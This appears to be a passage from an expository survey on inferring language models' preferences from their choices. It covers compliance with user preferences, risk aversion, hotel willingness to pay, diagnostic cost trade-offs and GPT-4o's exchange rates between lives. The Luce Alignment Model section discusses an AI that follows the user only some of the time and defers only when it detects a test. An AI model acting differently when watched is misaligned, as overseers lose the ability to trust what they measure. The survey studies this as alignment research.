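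Only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5% satisfy the mixture model, so passing the tests is not trivial. But an AI model can pass without preferring any gamble. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so one that always named the first gamble would have a choice probability of 0.5 for every pair, which would count in favour of the mixture model. Position bias might therefore explain some of the good results, particularly for the untuned models. The tests use only pairs, so they also can't distinguish a logit from other random utility models. Song and colleagues suggest testing regularity next.

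### The Luce Alignment Model

When an AI chooses on someone's behalf, its answers may mix that person's preferences with preferences of its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a mixed logit with two types for this situation and calls it the *Luce Alignment Model*. Write u for the weights (the exp(V) of earlier formulas) that describe the user's choices and v for those that describe the AI's own. The probability that the AI picks option x is

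P(x) = α · u(x) / [sum of u over the menu] + (1 − α) · v(x) / [sum of v over the menu]

The parameter α is the AI's *compliance*, the probability that it follows the user's preferences on a given occasion. *Alignment* is the similarity between u and v. If α were close to 1, an AI with quite different preferences could still act almost exactly as the user would, while an AI with the same preferences as the user would do so at any α. These two AIs look the same in the data, but a small drop in compliance would change the first AI's behavior much more.

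Suleymanov proves that the AI's choices satisfy IIA only if α is 0, α is 1, or u and v are proportional. So under this model, if the AI's choices violate IIA, the AI has different preferences from the user and follows the user only some of the time.

If the researcher can also observe the user's own choices, the violation reveals how often. Suleymanov's example has three options:

| Chooser | X, Y, Z from the full menu | X, Y from the pair |
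|---|---|---|
| User (observed) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| AI (observed) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| AI's own preferences (inferred) | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |

On the full menu, the AI seems indifferent. But the odds of X over Y are 1 there and 7/8 in the pair, which violates IIA. The *own instability* measures the violation. It is the AI's probability of X on the full menu times its probability of Y in the pair, minus the same product with X and Y exchanged:

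(1/3)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 1/45

The *composite instability* uses the AI's probabilities for one menu and the user's for the other, does this both ways round, and adds the results:

[(1/3)(2/5) − (1/3)(3/5)] + [(1/2)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15)] = 2/45

Compliance is the own instability divided by the composite instability, so α is 1/2.

The formula follows from the assumption that the AI's own choices satisfy IIA. If we subtract α times the user's probabilities from the AI's and rescale, we should get those choices, so the odds of X over Y in the remainder must be equal on both menus. This gives an equation for α. The terms in α² cancel because the user's choices also satisfy IIA, so there is only one solution. With α at 1/2, the remainder gives the last row of the table, and v is proportional to 1, 2 and 3, so the AI's own ranking is the reverse of the user's.

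Comparing X with Z can't reveal α, because the AI's odds of X over Z are even both on the full menu and when only those two are available. The violations can also be small. With 2,000 answers from the AI to each of the two menus in the table, the own instability of 1/45 would be only about 1.9 standard errors above zero.

If the researcher sees only the AI's choices, they also can't tell which set of preferences belongs to the user. Exchanging u with v and α with 1 − α only reverses the order of the two terms in the sum, so every choice probability stays the same. The data can still show that two sets of preferences are present and how different they are.

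Recovering even this much takes at least four options. For each option, Suleymanov derives a cubic equation whose solutions include its weights under both u and v. The third solution is usually spurious, and the researcher can rule it out because it implies a different value of α from the other options. In a worked example with four options, the true weights are 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the user and 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the AI, and α is 3/4. The method recovers both sets of weights, but it doesn't identify which set is the user's. An AI that follows a user with the second set a quarter of the time and otherwise pursues the first would make the same choices. Knowing that the user prefers the fourth option to the first would be enough to identify the user's set.

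If the AI's choices satisfy IIA and the user's choices are unknown, the model allows three possibilities: the AI shares the user's preferences, follows them completely, or ignores them completely.

Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, since an AI might defer to the user only when it detects a test. The ambiguity limits this comparison because it can leave two possible values for compliance. If compliance is 0.9 in the laboratory and either 0.6 or 0.4 in ordinary use, it is lower in ordinary use either way. But if it is either 0.9 or 0.1 in ordinary use, it could be unchanged or almost completely reversed.

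The inferences assume that both the user's preferences and the AI's own follow Luce's formula, and that α is the same on every menu. Suleymanov notes that the assumption about the user is harmless in a laboratory, where the researcher can invent a user whose choices satisfy it. The other assumptions are partly testable. If they hold, every pair and menu with a violation should give the same α, and the AI must pick each option at least α times as often as the user does. If the AI defers to the user on short menus and not on long ones, the estimates of α should disagree.

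A more basic assumption is that the AI alternates between two sets of preferences rather than blending them. Suppose the user's utilities for X, Y and Z are 2, 1 and 0, and the AI's own are 0, 1 and 2. If the AI gives the user's utilities a weight of 90% and its own 10% in every decision, it chooses according to utilities of 1.8, 1 and 0.2. Its choices follow a single logit and satisfy IIA, but they differ from the user's. Under the Luce Alignment Model, this combination implies that α is 0, so the AI would appear to ignore the user completely even though it gives the user's utilities 90% of the weight.

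The opposite error can also occur when an AI has no preferences of its own but interprets the user's instructions in two different ways. Its choices will violate IIA, and the model will attribute one of the interpretations to the AI's own preferences. Suleymanov's paper is theoretical and uses invented data, so it doesn't show how often either error would occur with real systems.

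## Estimated attitudes to risk, price and diagnostic error

When options differ in several attributes, a fitted logit gives each attribute a weight. The size of each weight depends on how large the random errors are, but dividing one weight by another cancels this out and gives the rate at which the AI trades one attribute for the other. Researchers have used language models' choices to estimate how much return they give up to avoid risk, how much they pay for a better hotel room, and how many false alarms they accept to avoid missing one disease.

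### The choices and what they identify

Buchanan and Foster collected the portfolio choices in June 2026. They showed 680 pairs of portfolios to each open-weight model and 400 to each proprietary model, with each pair in both orders. They took 20 answers per order from the proprietary models. They then estimated the risk aversion β in the earlier formula, V = μ − β · R, which subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return.

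Yamin and colleagues gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (once with high and once with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The questions concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. In one session the AI reports the probability p that the patient has the condition. In another it diagnoses the condition, rules it out or defers. If c(FP), c(FN) and c(defer) are the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, the expected costs are

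- diagnose: (1 − p) · c(FP)
- rule out: p · c(FN)
- defer: c(defer)

The logit sets each action's systematic utility to minus its expected loss. With the invented losses used earlier (1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for a deferral), ruling the disease out has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.125, diagnosing it does when p is above 0.5, and deferring does in between.

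*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* has models choose between two hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms differ in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranges from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Combining these attributes gives 480 different rooms, and each room appears once in a set of 240 pairs.

An online shop has more features to vary than a short description does. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) presents ACES, a mock online shop where the shopper is an AI that reads images and text. The researchers control the whole shop, so they can change its features at random and measure how the AI's choices respond.

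| What the AI chooses | What its choices identify | What the researcher has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| One of two portfolios | The extra return that makes up for extra risk | The utility formula is right, and the AI believes the stated figures |
| Diagnose, rule out or defer | The cost of a missed disease or a deferral, measured in false alarms | The cost formula is right, and the AI acts on the probability it reports |
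| One of two hotel rooms | The price difference that makes up for a missing attribute | Each attribute adds the same utility in every room |
| A product in a mock shop | The effect on choices of changing one feature | Nothing about utility, until the researcher turns effects into exchange rates |

The prompts also differ in whose preferences the AI is meant to express. Buchanan and Foster ask about "your annual financial portfolio". In the hotel prompt, the AI is an assistant to a user who relies on it for every decision. An AI that pays a lot for free cancellation may be guessing what travellers want or expressing its own preference, and the fitted weights would be the same either way.

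### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

*Willingness to pay* for an attribute is the price increase that would exactly cancel the utility the attribute adds. In a logit it is

willingness to pay = −(weight of the attribute) / (weight of price)

For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fitted weights imply that a harbour view adds 6.18 to a room's utility and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.0234, so the view is worth about HK$264 (6.18/0.0234).

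The table gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars, first with the rooms in their original order and then with the two rooms in each pair swapped. The human figures and the list of attributes come from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of hotel guests.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
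| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than the human guests did, and club access and free cancellation much more. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* uses the human figures for comparison, not as correct answers. The difference between the estimates from the two room orders gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Swapping the order more than tripled GPT-4o's estimate for the view, while Gemini's estimates for the view, the floor and the minibar hardly changed.

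The paper states that the errors are normally distributed, but its model is a logit, which normal errors don't produce. This slip has little effect on the results, because for choices between two options, switching to normal errors would shrink all the weights by about the same factor and leave their ratios almost unchanged.

The error is harder to interpret. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so there was almost no decoding noise. If an AI's utilities followed the linear formula exactly, some set of weights would predict every one of its answers, and no finite estimates would exist. The error must therefore mainly reflect what the formula leaves out. For example, an AI might value club access more in a room that already has a harbour view. The paper attributes the error to unobserved variation between the pairs of rooms.

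Gemini's weight on price, per standard deviation of price, was about eleven times Llama's. Decoding noise was too small to explain much of this gap, which arises mainly because a linear formula predicts Gemini's answers better. The *pseudo-R²*, which measures how much the attributes improve the log-likelihood over a model with only a constant, was 0.92 for Gemini and 0.63 for Llama.

The researchers also tried four smaller models but left them out of the results. Some always chose the first room, and some had a positive weight on price, which would mean they liked paying more. The paper's conclusion that larger models have interpretable willingness to pay seems fair, but it describes only the three models that remained after the others failed.

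### How much risk the models accept

Every model that Buchanan and Foster tested was risk-averse. Among the open-weight models, the estimates of β range from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. The estimates for the five proprietary models, all versions of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, fall between 0.004 and 0.007.

Portfolio A from the earlier example has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. If the standard deviation rose to 20%, Qwen3-8B would need a return of about 6% to be indifferent between the new portfolio and the original, and Ministral would need about 9%. Portfolio C, with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, has a higher utility than A for any β below 0.0088. The fitted utility of A is therefore higher than that of C for Ministral and the smaller Llama model, and lower for the other ten models.

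For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with a compact table and with neutrally worded sentences:

| Model | β, main prompt | β, compact table | β, neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
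| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

All 21 estimates are positive, which is good evidence that these models generally dislike risk in this task. The estimates are much weaker evidence of how the models compare. A different model is the most risk-averse under each wording, and all seven would prefer C to A under either alternative wording. Written reasoning also changed β, which fell by more than 40% for Ministral and the smaller Llama and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B.

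The slope κ, which converts utility into token scores, varied far more than β. It was 0.039 for the smaller Llama and 1.482 for Gemma 4. In the original question about portfolios A and B, both models' fitted utilities favour B. With position bias removed, however, the fitted formula predicts that Gemma 4 would choose B 99.95% of the time and the smaller Llama 53%. For the reasons given earlier, we can't conclude that Gemma 4 cares more about money.

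The utility formula fits well on the pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected for statistical efficiency, where it explains 89% to 98% of the variance in the open-weight models' score gaps. On randomly chosen pairs, it explains only 48% to 71%. Some of this drop is expected, because the selected pairs differ more in return and risk, which leaves more variance for the formula to explain. But token scores contain no sampling noise, so the unexplained variance on the random pairs is misfit. A single β is a decent summary of these models' choices but would often give the wrong strength for a particular preference.

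### Six tests of consistency

Before interpreting β as a preference, Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 to 1 on six properties that a stable utility should have.

| Score | What it measures | Range across twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability that the answer is one of the permitted labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How evenly the AI splits its choices when both labels describe the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
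| Monotonicity | How often the AI favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | How often the AI favours X over Z after favouring X over Y and Y over Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | How often a gradual change from a worse portfolio to a better one passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| IIA | How stable the odds between two portfolios are when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

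(The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table has 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5.)

The perfect scores are on the easiest tests. Monotonicity, for example, only requires the AI to give the clearly better portfolio more than half of the probability after the correction for position.

The models do worst on reflexivity. Nine of the twelve score below 0.1, which means that they gave one label at least 95% of the probability, on average, when both labels described the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position also matters when the portfolios differ, although they argue that the reflexivity failures have no economic consequence because the AI gets the same portfolio either way. The open-weight models picked the same position in both orders for 14% of pairs in which a higher return came with a higher risk, and for 42% of pairs that the utility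 formula rates as equal. They never did so when one portfolio was clearly better. Whoever writes the menu could therefore decide some choices between different portfolios by listing one first.

The IIA score is calculated as

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 15. The smaller Llama's score of 0.920 corresponds to 0.16, or a change of about 18% in the odds.

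D is measured in log-odds, which are larger to begin with in a model with a high κ, so D alone makes Gemma 4 look far less stable than the smaller Llama. Dividing D by κ expresses the change as a difference in return. The result is about 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for the smaller Llama, which reverses the ranking, though these conversions are rough because the published scores are averages over many menus. The IIA score alone is therefore a poor way to compare how much a third option disturbs two models' utilities.

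Estimating the odds by counting sampled answers lowers the score further. Suppose an indifferent AI satisfies IIA exactly, and a researcher estimates its odds from 50 answers to each of two menus. Chance differences between the two counts would lower its average score to about 0.85. The scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which Buchanan and Foster had to estimate this way, therefore exaggerate the violations somewhat. But those scores range from 0.301 to 0.586, which is probably too low for chance alone to explain.

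Buchanan and Foster also report that the IIA and reflexivity scores vary together strongly, and suggest that sensitivity to position makes the odds fragile. Their table gives this little support, since the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a reflexivity score of 0.000 and an IIA score of 0.802, while Gemma 2 has a reflexivity score of 0.797 and an IIA score of 0.327.

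### Personas and product descriptions

Willingness to pay can change greatly when the prompt describes the buyer. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, the researchers told the AI that the user was either a student travelling on a tight budget or a business traveller whose company was paying for everything.

With the student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Price alone predicts every answer, so the weight on price has no finite estimate, and the data show only that no combination of extras outweighed any price difference on offer. GPT-4o and Llama chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs. Their estimates for a harbour view were slightly negative, at about −HK$20, probably because they chose the more expensive room too rarely for a reliable estimate.

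With the business traveller, estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. No two rooms in the experiment differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the choices could not show that an AI would pay such amounts. The estimates are so large because they are calculated by dividing by the weight on price, which is close to zero. A safer conclusion is that price barely affected these choices. When the researchers also included three past choices of the more expensive room, Gemini's weight on price became positive, which made its estimated willingness to pay meaningless.

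These shifts may be appropriate, since an assistant should spend more freely when an employer is paying. But they make it hard to attribute a willingness to pay to the model itself, because the estimates without a persona may only reflect the kind of traveller the model assumes by default.

The estimates also depended on how the hotel was described. Removing the original prompt's mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the average estimate for club access in all three models. A longer description of the harbour view, with sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled the estimate for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

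The paper treats this as a way to manipulate AI assistants, and hotels could try it, but the added words also carry information. A club with free breakfast is worth more than one that may not serve any, so a person might also pay more for it. A cleaner test would change the length or tone of the description and keep the facts the same.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* predicts that sellers will use their own AI systems to adjust product listings in anticipation of how AI buyers behave. Its mock shop is suited to studying such adjustments because random changes to a page separate the effect of one feature from the effects of other features that usually come with it. In a real shop, the product at the top of the page may also be the best one. If the researcher assigns positions at random, any average difference in sales between positions must come from the position.

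That result requires no assumption about Gumbel errors or even about utility. A logit is useful for comparing effects. Suppose the first position raises the log-odds of a purchase by 0.5, and each extra dollar in price lowers them by 0.1. Moving a product to the first position then has the same effect as a $5 discount. This ratio is calculated in the same way as willingness to pay, but nobody would say that the AI values the position, so such a ratio doesn't by itself show a preference.

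### Reported and inferred costs

Asking an AI for its exchange rates would be easier than inferring them from its choices. Yamin and colleagues asked each AI how bad a false positive, a false negative and a deferral were relative to one another, first in general and then for particular patients. They then calculated how often the AI's decision had the lowest expected loss, given those answers and its reported probability, and repeated the calculation with the weights that the logit had inferred from its decisions.

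| Model | Reported costs, in general | Reported costs, per patient | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with the AI's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

For every model, the inferred costs match the decisions better than the reported costs do, though barely so for Llama when it reports costs per patient. The models usually reported a higher cost for a missed disease, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

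Inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the reported costs, they were fitted to the same decisions used to compute the score. A fairer test would infer the costs from decisions about half of the patients and score them on the other half. But the logit estimates only three costs, so overfitting is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

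A high score can also come from uniform behaviour. Yamin and colleagues found that some models almost always deferred for some conditions, which gives an inferred deferral cost near zero. An AI that deferred for every patient would match such costs perfectly without weighing anything. This may explain GPT-5's results on diabetes, where its decisions with minimal reasoning matched the inferred costs 98.6% of the time and the reported costs 0.0% of the time.

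The paper concludes that the models can't accurately describe the costs behind their decisions. A milder explanation is possible, because the models were asked "What do you think the relative costs should be", which is a question about good medical practice. A doctor could sincerely answer that missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm and still act with more or less caution than that in the clinic. Also, in the question about costs, deferral means sending the patient for further testing, whereas in the decision prompt the AI is only asked whether it can make a decision. An AI might consider further tests expensive and still readily admit that it is unsure.

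The last column of the table casts more doubt on the inferred costs. There, the decision prompt includes the probability that the same AI had reported in a separate session. The AI therefore receives no new medical information, yet it defers less and its inferred costs change substantially. As described earlier, the original inferred costs may be wrong, or seeing a number may make the AI more willing to decide.

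Random errors in the reported probabilities seem to matter little. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median inferred cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports for each patient changed these medians by less than 2%. Neither check would detect the consistent misreporting described earlier.

### Changing the exchange rate with a prompt

If inferred costs describe something real, they should help predict how the AI responds to new instructions. Yamin and colleagues put a set of target costs into the prompt and inferred the costs again from the new decisions. The cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but often stopped short or went past it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, but even its ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning.

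They then tested whether the fitted model could forecast how much a prompt would help. They simulated a decision-maker that always takes the action with the lowest expected cost, using the AI's inferred costs and reported probabilities. They replaced the inferred costs with the target costs and calculated the percentage by which total losses would fall. They compared this forecast with the actual fall after giving the AI the target costs. A second experiment supplied the correct probability for each patient instead of target costs. The table shows the correlation between the forecast and actual improvements.

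| What the prompt supplies | Forecast that changes only this | Forecast that also uses costs inferred after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Correct probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.56 is moderate support for the model, since the forecast used only decisions made before the new instruction. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the target costs with the costs the AI appeared to follow after the instruction. Most of the error in the first forecast therefore seems to come from the AI adopting the target costs imperfectly. But the researchers inferred the replacement costs from the same decisions whose results they were forecasting, so the second forecast was not a prediction in the ordinary sense.

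The forecast failed when the AI was given probabilities. The cases forecast to improve most tended to improve slightly less than the others. Predicted and actual improvement were positively correlated only when the forecast also used the costs inferred from the AI's new decisions. Supplying a probability had changed both what the AI believed and how it appeared to weigh deferral against diagnostic errors. Someone who assumed that the costs fitted to the original decisions would stay fixed would have misjudged the effect of giving the AI better information.

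All four correlations combine results from only 16 pairings of a model with a medical condition, each at several target costs. Results from the same pairing probably resemble each other, so the paper's very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Training in a known risk attitude

With an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true β, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. Buchanan and Foster got around this by *fine-tuning* the smaller Llama model, which means training it further on a narrow task. They chose a value of β and trained the model until its score gap for each pair of portfolios was close to

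κ · [(difference in μ) − β · (difference in R)]

They then estimated β from pairs the model had not seen in training. With a target of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, the estimate was 0.000087. With a target of 0.0045, it was 0.00456. The paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but this is inconsistent with its own standard errors, because the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets. The differences are tiny in practical terms, at least for the second model, whose estimate is off by about 1%.

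After training, the utility formula was nearly exact for these models and explained more than 99% of the variance in their indifference data. The experiment therefore shows that the estimator works when the formula is right, but not that the formula is right for a model that nobody has trained to follow it.

Fine-tuning also improved consistency, but only because Buchanan and Foster trained for it, with penalties for favouring a label and for changing the odds when a worse portfolio was added to the menu. The model with the lower β reached 0.994 for reflexivity and 0.948 for IIA. An earlier version, trained without most of these penalties, recovered the same β to four decimal places but scored only 0.606 and 0.355. A researcher could therefore estimate an AI's risk aversion almost perfectly from its choices between two portfolios and still be badly wrong about its choices among three.

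## Utilities over states of the world and exchange rates

Weights on a few shared attributes can describe how an AI chooses among portfolios or among hotel rooms. But no short list of attributes covers both a pet parrot and a rise in interest rates, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each option its own utility. They then calculated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would exchange for a life in another. This calculation requires assumptions beyond those in the rest of their study.

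### Five hundred outcomes

"Utility Engineering" appeared in February 2025, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. The study uses 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some happen to the AI, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others happen to the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid causing global devastation. In each prompt, the AI sees two options described as "observations about the state of the world" and says which implied state it would prefer.

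Eighteen open-weight and five proprietary models answered these questions. The best of them are now well behind the frontier. Each model answered every selected pair ten times in each order at temperature 1. For 500 outcomes, the selection procedure described earlier selects 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs. Each outcome appears in about 36 of them, and each model gives about 179,000 answers.

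### A variance for every outcome

In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where μ is an outcome's mean utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If every outcome had the same variance, the predictions would be close to those of a Bradley-Terry model.

Separate variances allow choice patterns that the Bradley-Terry model rules out. In that model, if an AI chooses equally often between two options, it must also choose each of them equally often over any third. Suppose instead that X and Y both have a mean utility of 2 and Z has a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 for X and Z and 3 for Y. The AI then chooses X over Z 92% of the time but Y over Z only 74% of the time, although it chooses equally often between X and Y.

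A large variance therefore describes an outcome that the AI finds hard to compare with anything else. It could explain why the AI in the earlier example always picks $101 over $100 but chooses almost at random between either amount and a painting. But the model still assumes that the errors are independent. Because the painting and the same painting with a dollar attached would both have a large variance, the model would wrongly predict a nearly random choice between them.

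The extra parameters also make the model harder to test. Three outcomes give three choice probabilities but four unknowns (two differences in means and two relative variances), so the utilities are not identified. Four outcomes give six of each. The probabilities outnumber the unknowns only with five or more outcomes, whereas data on three outcomes can already contradict a Bradley-Terry model. In this study, 8,965 pairs are more than enough to test about 1,000 parameters. But many answers are unanimous, and a wide gap in means with large variances predicts nearly the same answers for those pairs as a narrower gap with small variances.

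The size of a utility gap also becomes harder to interpret. A gap of 1 means that the AI chooses the better outcome 76% of the time if both standard deviations are 1, but only 59% of the time if both are 3. The order of the means is easier to interpret, because the model predicts that the AI will choose the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time, whatever the variances. The model therefore never predicts cyclic preferences.

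### How coherent the answers were

Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a simulated chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers that went to the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| New pairs for which the utilities predicted the more popular outcome | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Sets of three outcomes that formed a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

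The random chooser scores above 50% on the first measure because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The table converts the study's cycle rates from base-ten logarithms to percentages. The study's text puts the rate below 1% for the largest models, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 2.5%, but cycles are rare on either figure. Across the 23 models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

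GPT-4o's answers clearly aren't random, but it's harder to tell what its ordering of outcomes represents. If an AI always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet, its choices would contain no cycles and a set of utilities would predict them perfectly, yet nobody would say that it valued those outcomes. Coherence is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has values.

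The accuracy score is also weak evidence of how strong the preferences are, because it counts only which outcome won the majority. If the fitted model predicts that X beats Y 95% of the time and the true figure is 55%, the prediction counts as correct. Cubing every mean utility would change the distances between outcomes but keep their order, so the score would stay at exactly 92%. The score is therefore good evidence for the order of the outcomes but not for the distances between them, and the exchange rates depend on those distances.

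Mazeika and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the models by training *linear probes*, which predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it reads that outcome alone. The probes predicted choices little better than chance in Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. So when the larger model reads an outcome without seeing the alternative, it computes something that predicts its choices. That could be how good the outcome is, or how favourably people tend to write about such events.

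### Lotteries and free answers

Lotteries can test the distances between fitted utilities. If an AI maximises expected utility, its utility for a lottery should equal the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if $0 has a fitted utility of −1 and $100 has a fitted utility of 0, a 50% chance of each should have a utility of −0.5. This test is demanding because the distances between the prizes are inferred from how randomly the AI chooses between them, and they need not describe how it weighs probabilities.

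Mazeika and colleagues found that the average discrepancy between the two values fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The trend was weaker (−0.68) for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be an average of the utilities of the possible candidates winning.

These trends support the idea that the distances between utilities are meaningful, but they need a better benchmark. An AI that gave each lottery a utility somewhere between those of its prizes, ignoring the probabilities, would also have a fairly small error. If the prizes have utilities of 0 and 1 and are equally likely, a random utility between them is off by only 0.25 on average. Comparing the larger models' errors with this baseline would be more informative.

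Another experiment tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out and leaves. If only the final outcomes matter, the utility of working hard should be 70% of the way from the utility of burnout to the utility of promotion. More capable models had utilities closer to this pattern, and the fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely. But an AI that liked hard work and promotions for unrelated reasons might show the same contrast.

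In the last of these tests, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of their answers. An AI that follows a random utility model perfectly can score about the same. In the earlier example of three portfolios with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the logit gives the best one a 66.5% chance of being picked.

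### From utilities to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, measured in quality-adjusted life years. They describe these preferences as morally concerning, and note that the model may deny ranking one country's people above another's if asked directly.

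To get these numbers, they first estimated utilities for different quantities of each good, such as different numbers of lives in one country. They then fitted a curve to the utilities for each good:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

N is the quantity and ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a measures how much the AI's utility changes as the quantity grows.

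Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope, and b is higher for Japan by 2.3. One Japanese life is then worth N American lives when

a · ln(N) = 2.3, so N = exp(2.3/a)

If a is 1, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. If a is 2, it is about 3 to 1, and if a is 0.5, it is about 100 to 1. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that the AI has a strong preference between countries, or that it has a weak preference and hardly responds to numbers. The table shows two hypothetical AIs, with a standard deviation of 1 for every outcome:

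| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope a | 1 | 0.2 |
| Utility gap between one Japanese and one American life | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| Chooses one Japanese life over one American life | 95% | 63% |
| Chooses 100 lives over one life in the same country | 99.9% | 74% |
| Exchange rate | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

AI 2 only mildly prefers the Japanese life. Its more serious fault is that it chooses one life over 100 about a quarter of the time, which the exchange rate alone doesn't show.

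If the slopes differ, no single exchange rate exists. Suppose the utility of N lives is ln(N) + 2.3 if they are Japanese and 2 · ln(N) if they are American. One Japanese life is worth about three American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth only about 32 American ones. The AI seems to favour Japanese lives at small numbers and American lives at large ones. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one rate for each pair of goods, which would hide such a reversal.

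The shape of the fitted curve can also affect the exchange rate. Suppose ten Japanese lives have a utility of 1, ten American lives have a utility of 0, and twenty American lives have a utility of 0.3. Extending a logarithmic curve through the two American points implies that about 100 American lives are worth ten Japanese ones, while a straight line implies about 43. Measuring utilities at larger quantities would show which curve is right. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve usually fits very well, and they left out goods whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05.

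Even an acceptable fit can leave the exchange rate uncertain, because converting utilities into lives magnifies errors. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in utility. An error of that size changes the estimated number of lives by a factor of 1.6 if the slope is 0.5, and by a factor of 3 if the slope is 0.2.

### When a tie-breaker looks like a bias

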